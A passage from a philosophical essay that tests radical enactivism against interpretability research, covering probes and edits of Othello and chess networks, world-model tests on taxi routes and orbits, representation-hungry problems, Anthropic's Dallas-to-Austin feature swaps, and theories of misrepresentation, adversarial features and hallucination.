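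These memories avoid one of Facchin's objections because the decoder draws the whole plan from a single state of the network, so all the information it uses is present at once. The transplants also show that the memory's contents affect success, but not that the decoded floor plan is responsible. To test this, researchers could alter a memory so that the decoder draws a wall across an open doorway, then see whether the agent goes around it. If it did, the agent would be acting on a structure that mirrors a house with a blocked doorway. A defender of content would say that the memory misrepresents the house, while a radical enactivist would say that the researchers had made the agent poorly attuned to its surroundings, though the two would agree on almost everything about how the agent works.

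The memories were also selective. Researchers recovered the agent's past positions less accurately for detours than for the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues say that the agent forgets its excursions because they don't help it reach the goal. An enactivist might take this as a sign that the memory prepares the agent for action and doesn't describe the house. But a selective memory could still describe the house, just as a road map that leaves out footpaths because drivers don't need them can still be right or wrong about the roads.

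Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that floor plans could be decoded from the memories of agents with a depth camera. The researchers suspect that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution. This is close to what Brooks would have predicted, since an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember where they are.

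## World models in networks trained to predict sequences

The blind agents had a goal to reach, and remembering the house helped them reach it. A network that only predicts sequences has no goal of this kind. If it still forms a model of whatever produced the sequences, this looks like an unusually clean case of internal representation, and it suggests an argument against radical enactivism:

1. A network trained only to predict sequences forms internal states that mirror the domain the sequences come from.
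2. The network uses these states to make its predictions.
3. Its predictions succeed because the states mirror the domain itself, and not merely patterns in the sequences.
4. States that mirror a domain and explain success in this way have content about it.
5. The network takes no part in social or linguistic practices.
6. Therefore content does not depend on such practices, and radical enactivism is false.

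Probes provide evidence about premise 1, and interventions provide evidence about premise 2. Premise 3 is much harder to test because researchers have to separate the domain from the sequences. Hutto and Myin reject premise 4, which adds a claim about content.

### Reading and editing the Othello board

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed board games for such research because the moves determine the exact position at every point. It tested models with simple prompts, whereas *Emergent World Representations* examined the network's internal workings. Li and colleagues wrote each Othello game as a list of the squares where the players placed their discs, leaving out the colours and the discs that each move turned over. They trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01%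 of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

Memorization can't explain this. In another run, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, which cut a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

A move in Othello is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line. Suppose the player to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has discs on D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. Playing on F4 is legal because it traps the opponent's two discs. If E4 belonged to the player to move, playing on F4 would trap nothing in that row, and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. Legality therefore depends on who holds each square, which can change many times during a game.

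Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while nonlinear probes of an untrained network were wrong at least 25%. This supports premise 1.

They then tested premise 2 by editing one square at a time, adjusting the activation in small steps until the probe's output showed the changed disc. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers drew on unedited information and could restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each following layer. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits and 2.68 without them, scored against the same altered board.

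Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations to encode boards that no legal game could reach. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result because the network could not have learned which moves usually follow such boards. Its later layers seem to work out legal moves from whatever board the activations encode.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* describes a linear code that made the edits much simpler. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used linear probes to label discs as black or white, the probes were right at most 75.0% of the time. With the labels "mine" and "yours", they reached 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a probe must combine ownership with whose turn it is to recover the disc's colour, which a weighted sum cannot do. To change a square,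 the researchers added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. These edits need no search guided by a complicated probe, so there is less reason to suspect that their success is due to the probe rather than the network.

### Later work on chess and Othello

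Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the method to chess. He trained a network to predict the next character in records of real games. Using linear probes, he found evidence of the board position in its activations, which he checked by editing the network's internal board. The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which affects their likely next moves. When Karvonen added a vector for skill to the activations, the network's win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. A player's skill isn't given in the move list or shown on the board, so the network had learned something about the players as well as the position.

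More recent research has mostly strengthened the case for premise 1. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found that their seven language models had learned very similar features of the Othello board. They reported up to 99% accuracy with a method they call unsupervised grounding. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on a mixture of Othello variants, some with altered rules and one with scrambled symbols for the squares. Linear probes could recover the position in each variant, although less well than in networks trained on a single game.

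*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether probes succeed because the list of moves already reveals most of the board. It compares each probe with a baseline, the accuracy possible for someone who knows where the players placed their discs but ignores every disc turned over since. The linear probe for black and white was right 74.5% of the time, which is below the baseline, so the placement of the discs fully explains its accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 98.6% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The network's activations therefore carry information about the effects of captures, which the list of moves does not record.

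### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses this model to predict legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already found that the steps don't always come in that order. From about the thirtieth move, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But the network still used its model of the board. When the researchers edited this model at positions from the second half of the game, the network's predictions followed the edited board, with an average of 0.11 errors.

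Researchers who traced the calculation neuron by neuron in 2024 found many narrow rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, because all three then belong to the player who just moved. But the neuron activates regardless of who held B4 and C4, so it sometimes pushes the wrong way and later layers have to correct the result. Its rule also doesn't carry over to similar rows elsewhere on the board.

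Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence of "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

The narrow rules are evidence against the network having discovered the general rule for turning discs over, although the research that found them could not rule out a general method working alongside them. They are much weaker evidence against the network having an internal model of the board. Local rules in the Othello network jointly adjust a code for the whole board, much as a surveyor combines many rough measurements into an accurate map, and editing this code changes the network's moves in the expected way. The network's simple routines seem to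 maintain a central model, whereas Brooks built his robots from simple routines so that they would not need one.

### Street maps from taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how legal predictions can be misleading evidence of a world model. The example is a game like Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with 1,000 rows, until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A program that always gives each column the same probability will predict a legal move more than 99% of the time, yet it keeps no record of the board.

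The researchers therefore used two tests of longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions and a continuation is legal from only one, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads there. The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections in the data. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns.

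By the usual measures, the networks did extremely well. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. One network, trained on the shortest routes, found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. The longer tests gave very different results, as they did for the two networks from the first Othello experiment, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

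| Training sequences | Same position, same continuations | Different positions, different continuations | Valid journeys or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest routes in varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

To create the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced each choice with a random legal alternative 10% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes usually could not recover from these wrong turns, as a driver with a map can.

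They also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

These results limit premise 1. A probe could find the taxi's location, but the network did not reliably treat that location as the same place when the taxi had arrived by another route. Its states matched the places better than the connections between them, and structural similarity requires both to match. The Othello network trained on random games passed these tests, but the one trained on championship games failed them, even though it predicted a legal move about 95% of the time.

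Varied training data seems to help networks learn world models. Championship players avoid bad moves and drivers on shortest routes avoid detours, so a network trained on their choices learns little about the other possible moves and routes. Most human writing is also purposeful, so results from the random Othello games may not generalize to language models.

### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the shape of their orbits before Isaac Newton explained those paths by gravity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used this history to ask what a network learns when it predicts orbits. They trained a network on planets' coordinates in 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions on new sequences had an R² above 0.9999.

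They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it only a small share of the correct answers. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should find this easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so the distance made no difference. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

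Networks also did poorly on a similar test with Othello. The researchers randomly labelled a small set of boards 0 or 1 and trained each network to predict the labels. If a network learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should give the same label to different lists of moves that end in the same position. A transformer, the type of network in the original experiment, scored 0.703 out of 1 on this measure after training on Othello, while a copy without that training scored 0.708. The networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They concluded that it often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

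This is compatible with the success of the earlier edits, because the edits test what a network uses in its original task, while the labels test what it uses to learn a new one. Someone who has memorized a bus timetable may be unable to estimate the speed of the bus, but the timetable still represents when the bus arrives. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence against content, though it counts against claims that a network has understood how its domain works.

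A network doesn't need to represent forces to predict an orbit. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws would fail the force test and still have a model of the solar system. But the network may not have had even a consistent model of Kepler's kind, since in the further tests it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), says the reason for the failure is unclear. It reserves "world model" for a causal account of why things happen, which is more than premise 1 requires.

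### The octopus and the coconuts

Even a perfect internal map would leave a problem for premise 3 if the network had dealt only with text. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), starting from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders much as the other would have. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text is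 in the same position.

Some philosophers reply that, even without direct contact with the world, the model's states can match its structure. Williams thinks they conclude this too quickly. One study found that a model's activations for colour words are arranged roughly like the colours themselves. This could be a coincidence. Or the model may rely on how people use the words, and its activations may match the colours only because people tend to use words for similar colours in similar ways.

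Like Gładziejewski, Williams thinks a correspondence can give a state content about the world only if the system exploits it. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and success at the task must depend on their match with the world. Williams assumes a theory of content based on structural correspondence and asks what follows for language models. Williams therefore shows what evidence premise 3 needs, but assumes something close to premise 4.

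Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They identified a vector that a language model added to its activations when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the model uses a relation between countries and cities, not just a separate association for each pair.

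Whether success depends on the world is harder to settle, because the answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at what training rewarded. Pretraining rewards predicting the probable next word, whether or not the resulting statement is true. Many models are then trained further, with human raters favouring helpful and honest answers, and Williams argues that this can give them the task of being correct.

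The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will also reward "Warsaw". Human feedback makes training depend on the truth only as far as the raters know it.

### The board or the transcript

Williams thinks a match between a model's activations and the world could explain the model's success even if its only task is to predict text, because using facts about the world is one way to predict what people will write. Researchers could test this with cases where the facts differ from the most common pairings in text. For example, texts may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the real capitals or the most common pairings, and see which adjustment improves the model's predictions more.

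One experiment comes close. Chen and colleagues (2023) moved the activations of two language models away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at naming the countries those cities are in. But as Williams points out, they tested only the match with real geography, not the match with patterns in the text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

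In Othello, it is especially hard to distinguish tracking the board from tracking a property of the move list. The rules and the moves together determine the board, so anything that mirrors the board also mirrors a fact about the list. The edits to unreachable boards and the comparison with the baseline rule out crude patterns, such as which square usually follows which, but they can't show that the network's states concern a board rather than a complicated property of the list.

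Othello games with unnoticed mistakes could show whether a network tracks the board on the table or the board implied by the rules and the list of moves. Suppose that players sometimes forget to turn over a trapped disc and carry on from the board in front of them. The list of moves doesn't record the mistake, so the two boards now differ. Researchers could train a network on many such games, edit its activations towards each board in turn, and see which edit makes the network assign a higher probability to the players' actual next moves.

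I expect the network to track the board on the table, because the players choose their moves by looking at it. That result would support premise 3 for this network and partly answer the octopus argument by showing that a transcript can carry the influence of a world the network never encounters. It might not apply to cases like the Polish capital, where most writers share the same mistake and the text reflects their beliefs.

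The original network is different again because its games were never played at a table. A program generated all 20 million at random, so each board existed only as a position the program calculated. If the network's states are about anything beyond the transcripts, they are about positions in an abstract game, like the thoughts of someone playing blindfold.

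## Problems thought to require internal representations

Many philosophers think that anti-representationalism fails on problems that Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called representation-hungry. Some of these problems concern things that are absent, whether out of sight, far away, merely possible or non-existent, as when someone plays chess blindfolded or imagines a holiday that they never take. Others require people to sort things by an abstract property when the things have no physical feature in common. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, mention the example of the Pope's belongings. His ring and his robes look nothing alike, but people can still think of them as belonging to one man.

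In their reply to Brooks and van Gelder, Clark and Toribio granted that a simple robot or a steam governor might work without representations, but only because the things it responds to are present and supply a signal.

### The argument for inner stand-ins

One of Clark and Toribio's examples concerns macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight by supporting a monkey that grooms her, so it is wise not to fight her groomers. Other macaques often avoid these groomers long after the grooming has stopped. The argument runs as follows:

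1. An animal or a person behaves intelligently towards something absent or abstract.
2. To do so, they need information about it.
3. The thing itself gives them no signal that they can use directly.
4. The information must therefore come from an internal state that stands in for the thing.

Clark added that, to handle abstract properties, the mind must map very different inputs to a common inner state that later processing can use.

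Clark and Toribio objected that anti-representationalists had drawn a general conclusion from easy cases. As Facchin points out in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026), they did not claim to have proved that representations are necessary, and they thought someone might one day explain the harder cases without them.

### Whether absence makes a difference

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, ask whether a thing's absence is in itself a reason to posit a representation of it. They imagine someone who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. Once the sideboard is gone, she still takes the same curved path in the dark. Its removal changed nothing in her, so if she could avoid it without representing it before, she is not representing it now.

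They admit that this is an odd case, because the sideboards people avoid are normally real. They therefore turn to visual imagery, where the object is normally absent. Imagining involves many of the same brain areas as seeing, and people who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it. If imagining is a partial re-enactment of seeing, it involves representations only if seeing does.

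Degenaar and Myin reply to the argument about abstract properties with the example of a small piece of iron. A person can move it by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it. These very different causes have a common effect, but the iron's movement doesn't represent them. The example leaves out part of Clark's point, which was that later processing uses the common state. But the iron could also close a circuit and ring a bell, and few people would say that this made its movement a representation. Degenaar and Myin allow that a state's wider role might make it a representation, but that would be a separate argument, which applies equally to things that are present and concrete.

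The category may also beg the question. If thinking about an absent thing simply means representing it, then such thinking trivially involves representation, but it doesn't follow that some part of the brain is a representation. Degenaar and Myin object to calling an inner state a representation merely because it plays a role in such thinking, since no finding in neuroscience could then count against the claim. Clark and Toribio rely on a notion of representation as a concrete stand-in physically present in the system. Facchin calls this notion "reified", a word borrowed from the philosopher Farid Zahnoun.

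### Doing without a stand-in

Kiverstein and Rietveld try to show how people can deal with absent things without internal stand-ins for them. Suppose someone at work wants to catch the 17.30 train home. The train is across town and hours away, but they can catch it by checking their watch, leaving the office on time and taking their usual route to the station. Each action responds to something present, and the longer activity of getting the train home constrains what they do at each moment.

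Kiverstein and Rietveld's harder case comes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who describes visualizing his childhood home, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest that he is pretending to do what he would do if he were looking at the room, using the same skills. A critic might object that he needs an internal model of the room to guide the pretence. They answer that the systematic correspondence is between his readiness to act and what the environment offers, so there is no need to look for a model in his head.

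This is less convincing than the train example, because Shapiro has no poster in front of him now. Something in him must explain why he imagines Hendrix rather than another musician. An enactivist can accept a lasting, specific change in his brain, as Myin did for the songbird, but that change then explains much of what others use a stand-in to explain. Kiverstein and Rietveld sketch only briefly how abstract thought develops, with children learning to notice complex similarities by taking part in conversation.

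Facchin objects to the step from the third premise to the conclusion. An absent thing gives no signal, but its surroundings may still supply information about it. A visitor who lands at Malpensa airport can find Milan's cathedral, some 60 kilometres away, with signs, a phone and help from local people. Some wasps use chemicals to mark places they have visited, so they don't have to remember them. In the macaque example, dominant monkeys often display obvious signs of their rank.

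Facchin also describes a neural network from 1988 that learned to distinguish rocks from mines by their sonar echoes, although no single feature of the sound separates the two. The network had no layers between its input and output. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in such layers, so he concludes that this one solved an abstract problem without representations.

These examples weaken the argument as a general rule, but Facchin acknowledges that they don't show that the visitor or the wasp has no internal representations. They also don't address cases such as dreaming, in which the surroundings offer little help. A language model answering a short question without a search tool also gets little help from its surroundings, so it is a good place to look for internal representations.

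### An intermediate state and a planned rhyme

To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Austin, though the sentence doesn't mention Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. These graphs chart how features inside a model contribute to one another and to its output. The graph for this sentence suggested that the model first activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

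The researchers then replaced the features for the intermediate step, Texas, with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features therefore helped to produce the answer, and the model used the replacements as one would expect if those features were about California. The blogger ht0324, reviewing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this result especially convincing.

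In a similar experiment on a more abstract relation, researchers replaced the model's values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". The model then completed "the opposite of small is" with "little", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares some of its features between languages, in more than twice the proportion found in a smaller model. A feature that responds to both "small" and the French "petit", which have no letters in common, is much like the common inner state that Clark described.

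A rhyme involves a different kind of absence, because the rhyming word hasn't been written yet. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model was already processing possible rhymes at the line break. "Habit" was another candidate, according to ht0324. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how the researchers could change the second line by removing "rabbit" or inserting another word, such as "green".

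A model that learns to predict each next word can benefit from preparing for later ones, although a researcher quoted by IBM thought such planning went beyond what the training objective would suggest. The model's calculations at later words use its activations at the line break, so training also adjusts those earlier calculations to reduce later errors.

An enactivist could treat the active "rabbit" feature as the start of writing "rabbit", much as Gallagher treats the sweeps in a rat's place cells. This reading fits less easily with the fact that two candidate words are active when the model writes only one. On either reading, the plan is about a word the model may write, and not necessarily about rabbits.

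The researchers selected these prompts, so the results show that the model can work this way but not how often it does. Similar interventions can fail, as the earlier one with countries and capitals often did.

### The look-up alternative

A model might also answer difficult questions by look-up, retrieving a stored answer for each input. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 works like this, and has no answer for 13 × 12. *Representation in large language models* treats look-up as the main alternative to representation and argues that look-up can't explain some of what models do. It cites the Othello network's success with unfamiliar openings and a 2022 experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick.

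Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples from one part of the colour range, each pairing a colour's name with a numerical code for its amounts of red, green and blue. They then asked it to name colours from another part of the range. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. They repeated the test after shifting all the codes systematically, so that each colour had an unfamiliar code but kept its relations to the others. The model did about as well, at 36%, but scored only 13% when they paired codes and names at random. Memorized pairs can't easily explain its success with the shifted codes, because those pairs were new and the model could still use the relations between colours.

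A defender of look-up can propose a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Suppose a translation program has stored the French word "chaton" for "kitten". It may also give "chaton" for the unfamiliar word "kitty", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. *Representation in large language models* replies that the program is comparing the input with stored representations of its features, so this is a form of representation, not an alternative to it. This is a fair reply by the paper's definition of representation, which doesn't require the possibility of error. But by that definition, a very simple sorting device could also count as having representations.

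The contrast with look-up needs care because a model could answer the Dallas question by look-up in two ways. It could store "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, or it could use one table to get from Dallas to Texas and another to get from Texas to Austin. For 1,000 cities and five facts about each of 50 states, a single table needs 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 entries. Two tables need only 1,000 + (50 × 5) = 1,250, because every city in a state uses the same five facts.

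The California experiment counts against the single table, which has no intermediate step to replace. It doesn't rule out the pair of tables, but that wouldn't matter to someone looking for a stand-in, because even if the model retrieves both steps from memory, the intermediate state carries the result of the first to the second.

### Writing the steps down

Language models can also solve problems by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model might write "Dallas is in Texas" and then use that sentence to find the capital. This resembles the external support that enactivists emphasize. Facchin's examples are sudoku players who write possible numbers in each square and bartenders who line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make.

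A language model calculates each word of its answer from activations determined by the text so far, and it has no separate place to store results. Once it has written an intermediate result such as "Texas", it can read the word back, so solving the rest of the problem isn't evidence that it kept an internal representation of that result throughout. It still needs internal processing to write the word and use it, as a sudoku player does with pencil marks.

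A model may answer better after writing out its reasoning even if it doesn't use what it wrote. Each extra word also lets it do more computation before it answers, and it may have reached the answer by another route. A better test is to change one step. Suppose a model is working out 47 × 36 and writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, for a total of 1,692. Researchers could change 282 to 292 and let it continue from there. If it answers 1,702, it used the written number, but if it still answers 1,692, it either noticed the mistake or didn't depend on that line.

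In the earlier study of chain-of-thought hidden states, moving states from one run to another sometimes led to success. This suggests that the activations behind the written steps can carry something useful for solving the problem, but it doesn't show that the model normally depends on the particular words it wrote.

### From a stand-in to content

Solving a representation-hungry problem doesn't by itself show that a system has an inner stand-in, because the answer could come from a single lookup table or from notes on a page. Clark and Toribio took their idea of a stand-in from the philosopher John Haugeland, who required a system to coordinate its behaviour with something not reliably present, by means of something that stands in for it as part of a more general scheme. The Dallas experiments are good evidence for a stand-in in roughly this sense, because the Texas features help the model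 answer correctly although the question doesn't mention Texas, and the California features can take their place.

Kiverstein and Rietveld think that any state with the function of standing in for something can fail in that function, and can therefore be correct or incorrect. They also think that computers, unlike living things, use internal representations to guide their behaviour, so they could accept that a language model contains a stand-in with content without changing their view of people. Hutto and Myin would deny that a state that fails in its function is therefore incorrect.

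Degenaar and Myin's sideboard argument applies here too. The Texas features presumably also activate when a question names Texas. If they have no content in that case, they don't gain any when the question leaves the name out.

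## Misrepresentation, hallucination and error

The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have content only if they can misrepresent something. Philosophers treat the possibility of error as the test of content, so a theory of content has to explain the standard by which a state is false.

Suppose a thermometer hangs in direct sunlight and reads 31 °C when the air is at 22 °C. Its bulb is at 31 °C, and the liquid has expanded as physics requires. The reading is false only if the thermometer is supposed to give the air temperature, and that standard comes from the people who make and use thermometers. If a brain or a network has content of its own, the standard for judging that content correct or mistaken must come from somewhere else.

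### A dog feature and a fox at dusk

Fodor's disjunction problem arises when a theory bases the standard of correctness on correlation alone. For example, an image classifier connected to a camera by a back door might have a feature that becomes active for dogs and also, in poor light, for foxes. Of its last 1,000 activations, 950 involved a dog and 50 involved a fox at dusk. The feature was right 95% of the time if it means "dog", but every time if it means "dog or fox at dusk". If the content is whatever correlates best, the feature has the second meaning. The cause of every later mistake would likewise become part of the content, so no state could be false.

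Dretske's notion of information leads to the same result more directly because it is factive, meaning that no state can carry false information, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out. Other notions of information may not be factive.

One answer is that the feature's function determines what it represents. Suppose people labelled the training images, and training weakened the responsible connections whenever the feature led the network to call a fox a dog. The feature survived because it detected dogs, so detecting dogs is its function, and it misrepresents the fox. But this depends on the labels. If the labellers couldn't tell foxes from dogs at dusk either, training rewarded the feature for responding to both animals, and its history fits "whatever people label as a dog" at least as well as "dog".

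Another answer is based on how the rest of the system uses the feature. Suppose the feature unlocks a dog flap. Unlocking the flap is useful only when a dog is outside, so the feature is false when a fox sets it off. Suppose someone also installs an exact copy of the network in a henhouse alarm. Dogs and foxes both kill hens, so there the feature does its job when a fox sets it off. The networks are identical, but the same response to a fox is an error in one and a success in the other.

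Even theories that agree on the function can disagree about whether the fox at dusk is misrepresented. Harding distinguishes a fault in the layers that produce a state from an "uncooperative" environment, in which those layers work normally but the inputs have changed. The fox at dusk could be a case of an uncooperative environment. Harding notes that supporters of the version of teleosemantics associated with the philosopher Karen Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations.

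### Four events that "error" covers

Researchers use the word "error" for at least four kinds of event in a network:

| Event | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A false output sentence | A language model gives 15 June as the birthday of someone born in autumn | The sentence is false by the ordinary standards of English |
| A false inner state | The Othello network's activations encode a black disc where the game has a white one | The network favours moves that are illegal on the real board |
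| A correct inner state that the output contradicts | An artificial agent selects one signal, but a different one goes out | The signal doesn't match the state behind it |
| A malfunction with no content | A tiny change to an image exploits a blind spot in one network's weights | The output changes, but no inner state need be false |

Hutto and Myin accept that sentences can be false. A false sentence therefore counts against their view only if it is evidence of a false inner state, which it often isn't.

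### False inner states

The edits to discs in the Othello network's activations are the clearest examples of what a false inner state would be. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test with grammar. If researchers edit a model's state for the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should give a higher probability to "is" as the next word. These edits show how a network behaves when someone makes its state wrong, but they do not show that its own mistakes arise this way.

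Harding's third condition is that a state must be able to misrepresent. Her test for this starts from a mistake the network has made by itself. In her hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has encoded "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the activation so that the probes' predictions move towards "noun", while probes for other properties give almost the same results as before. If BERT then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

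In symbols, let h be the activation, a the edit, g a probe and p the true label. The edit must satisfy

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

for every successful probe that plausibly reads the activation as the later layers do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from the truth. If a probe gave "noun" a probability of 20% before the edit and 90% after it, D falls from log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, to log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

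The test also helps separate kinds of error. If the activation already encoded "noun", there is nothing to correct and the fault lies in the later layers. If no probe can recover the part of speech from any of the network's activations, the network doesn't represent it, which Harding distinguishes from misrepresenting it. Researchers could apply the test to Othello by collecting the rare positions in which the network prefers an illegal move. They would check whether the probes find a wrong disc. If they do, the researchers would correct it and see whether the network then prefers a legal move.

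Others doubt that Harding's third condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls the condition redundant for beliefs, because a model that represents truth could always misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. The condition is redundant if "represents truth" implies accuracy conditions, but then a radical enactivist will dispute that the model represents truth.

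### Images that fool a network

A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat. Many researchers regarded these adversarial examples as aberrations, until Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. In their definition, a feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other:

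E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

E is the average over all images. A feature is robust if it stays useful even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, robust or not.

To show that networks learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of altered pictures. They took a picture of, say, a dog, chose another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the picture very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". The whole set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. The robust features, which are the ones people recognize, were of little or no use for predicting the labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur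 in unaltered pictures of cats.

The fooled network may therefore have responded to something that is really in the picture. The disjunction problem arises again here, because the network's internal feature is false if it means "cat" but accurate if it means "pattern typical of cats". Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability "human-centric", because standard training does not favour an ear or a tail over any other equally predictive pattern. This helps the enactivist's case, although a defender of functional accounts of content can reply that the patterns were useful in training only because they occurred with cats.

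It is less clear how useful the non-robust features are more generally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that don't directly use predictive features and seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. In these cases there may be nothing for an inner state to be right or wrong about. The label "cat" is still wrong by human standards, but "malfunction" seems to be a complete description of the event.

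### Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all wrong.

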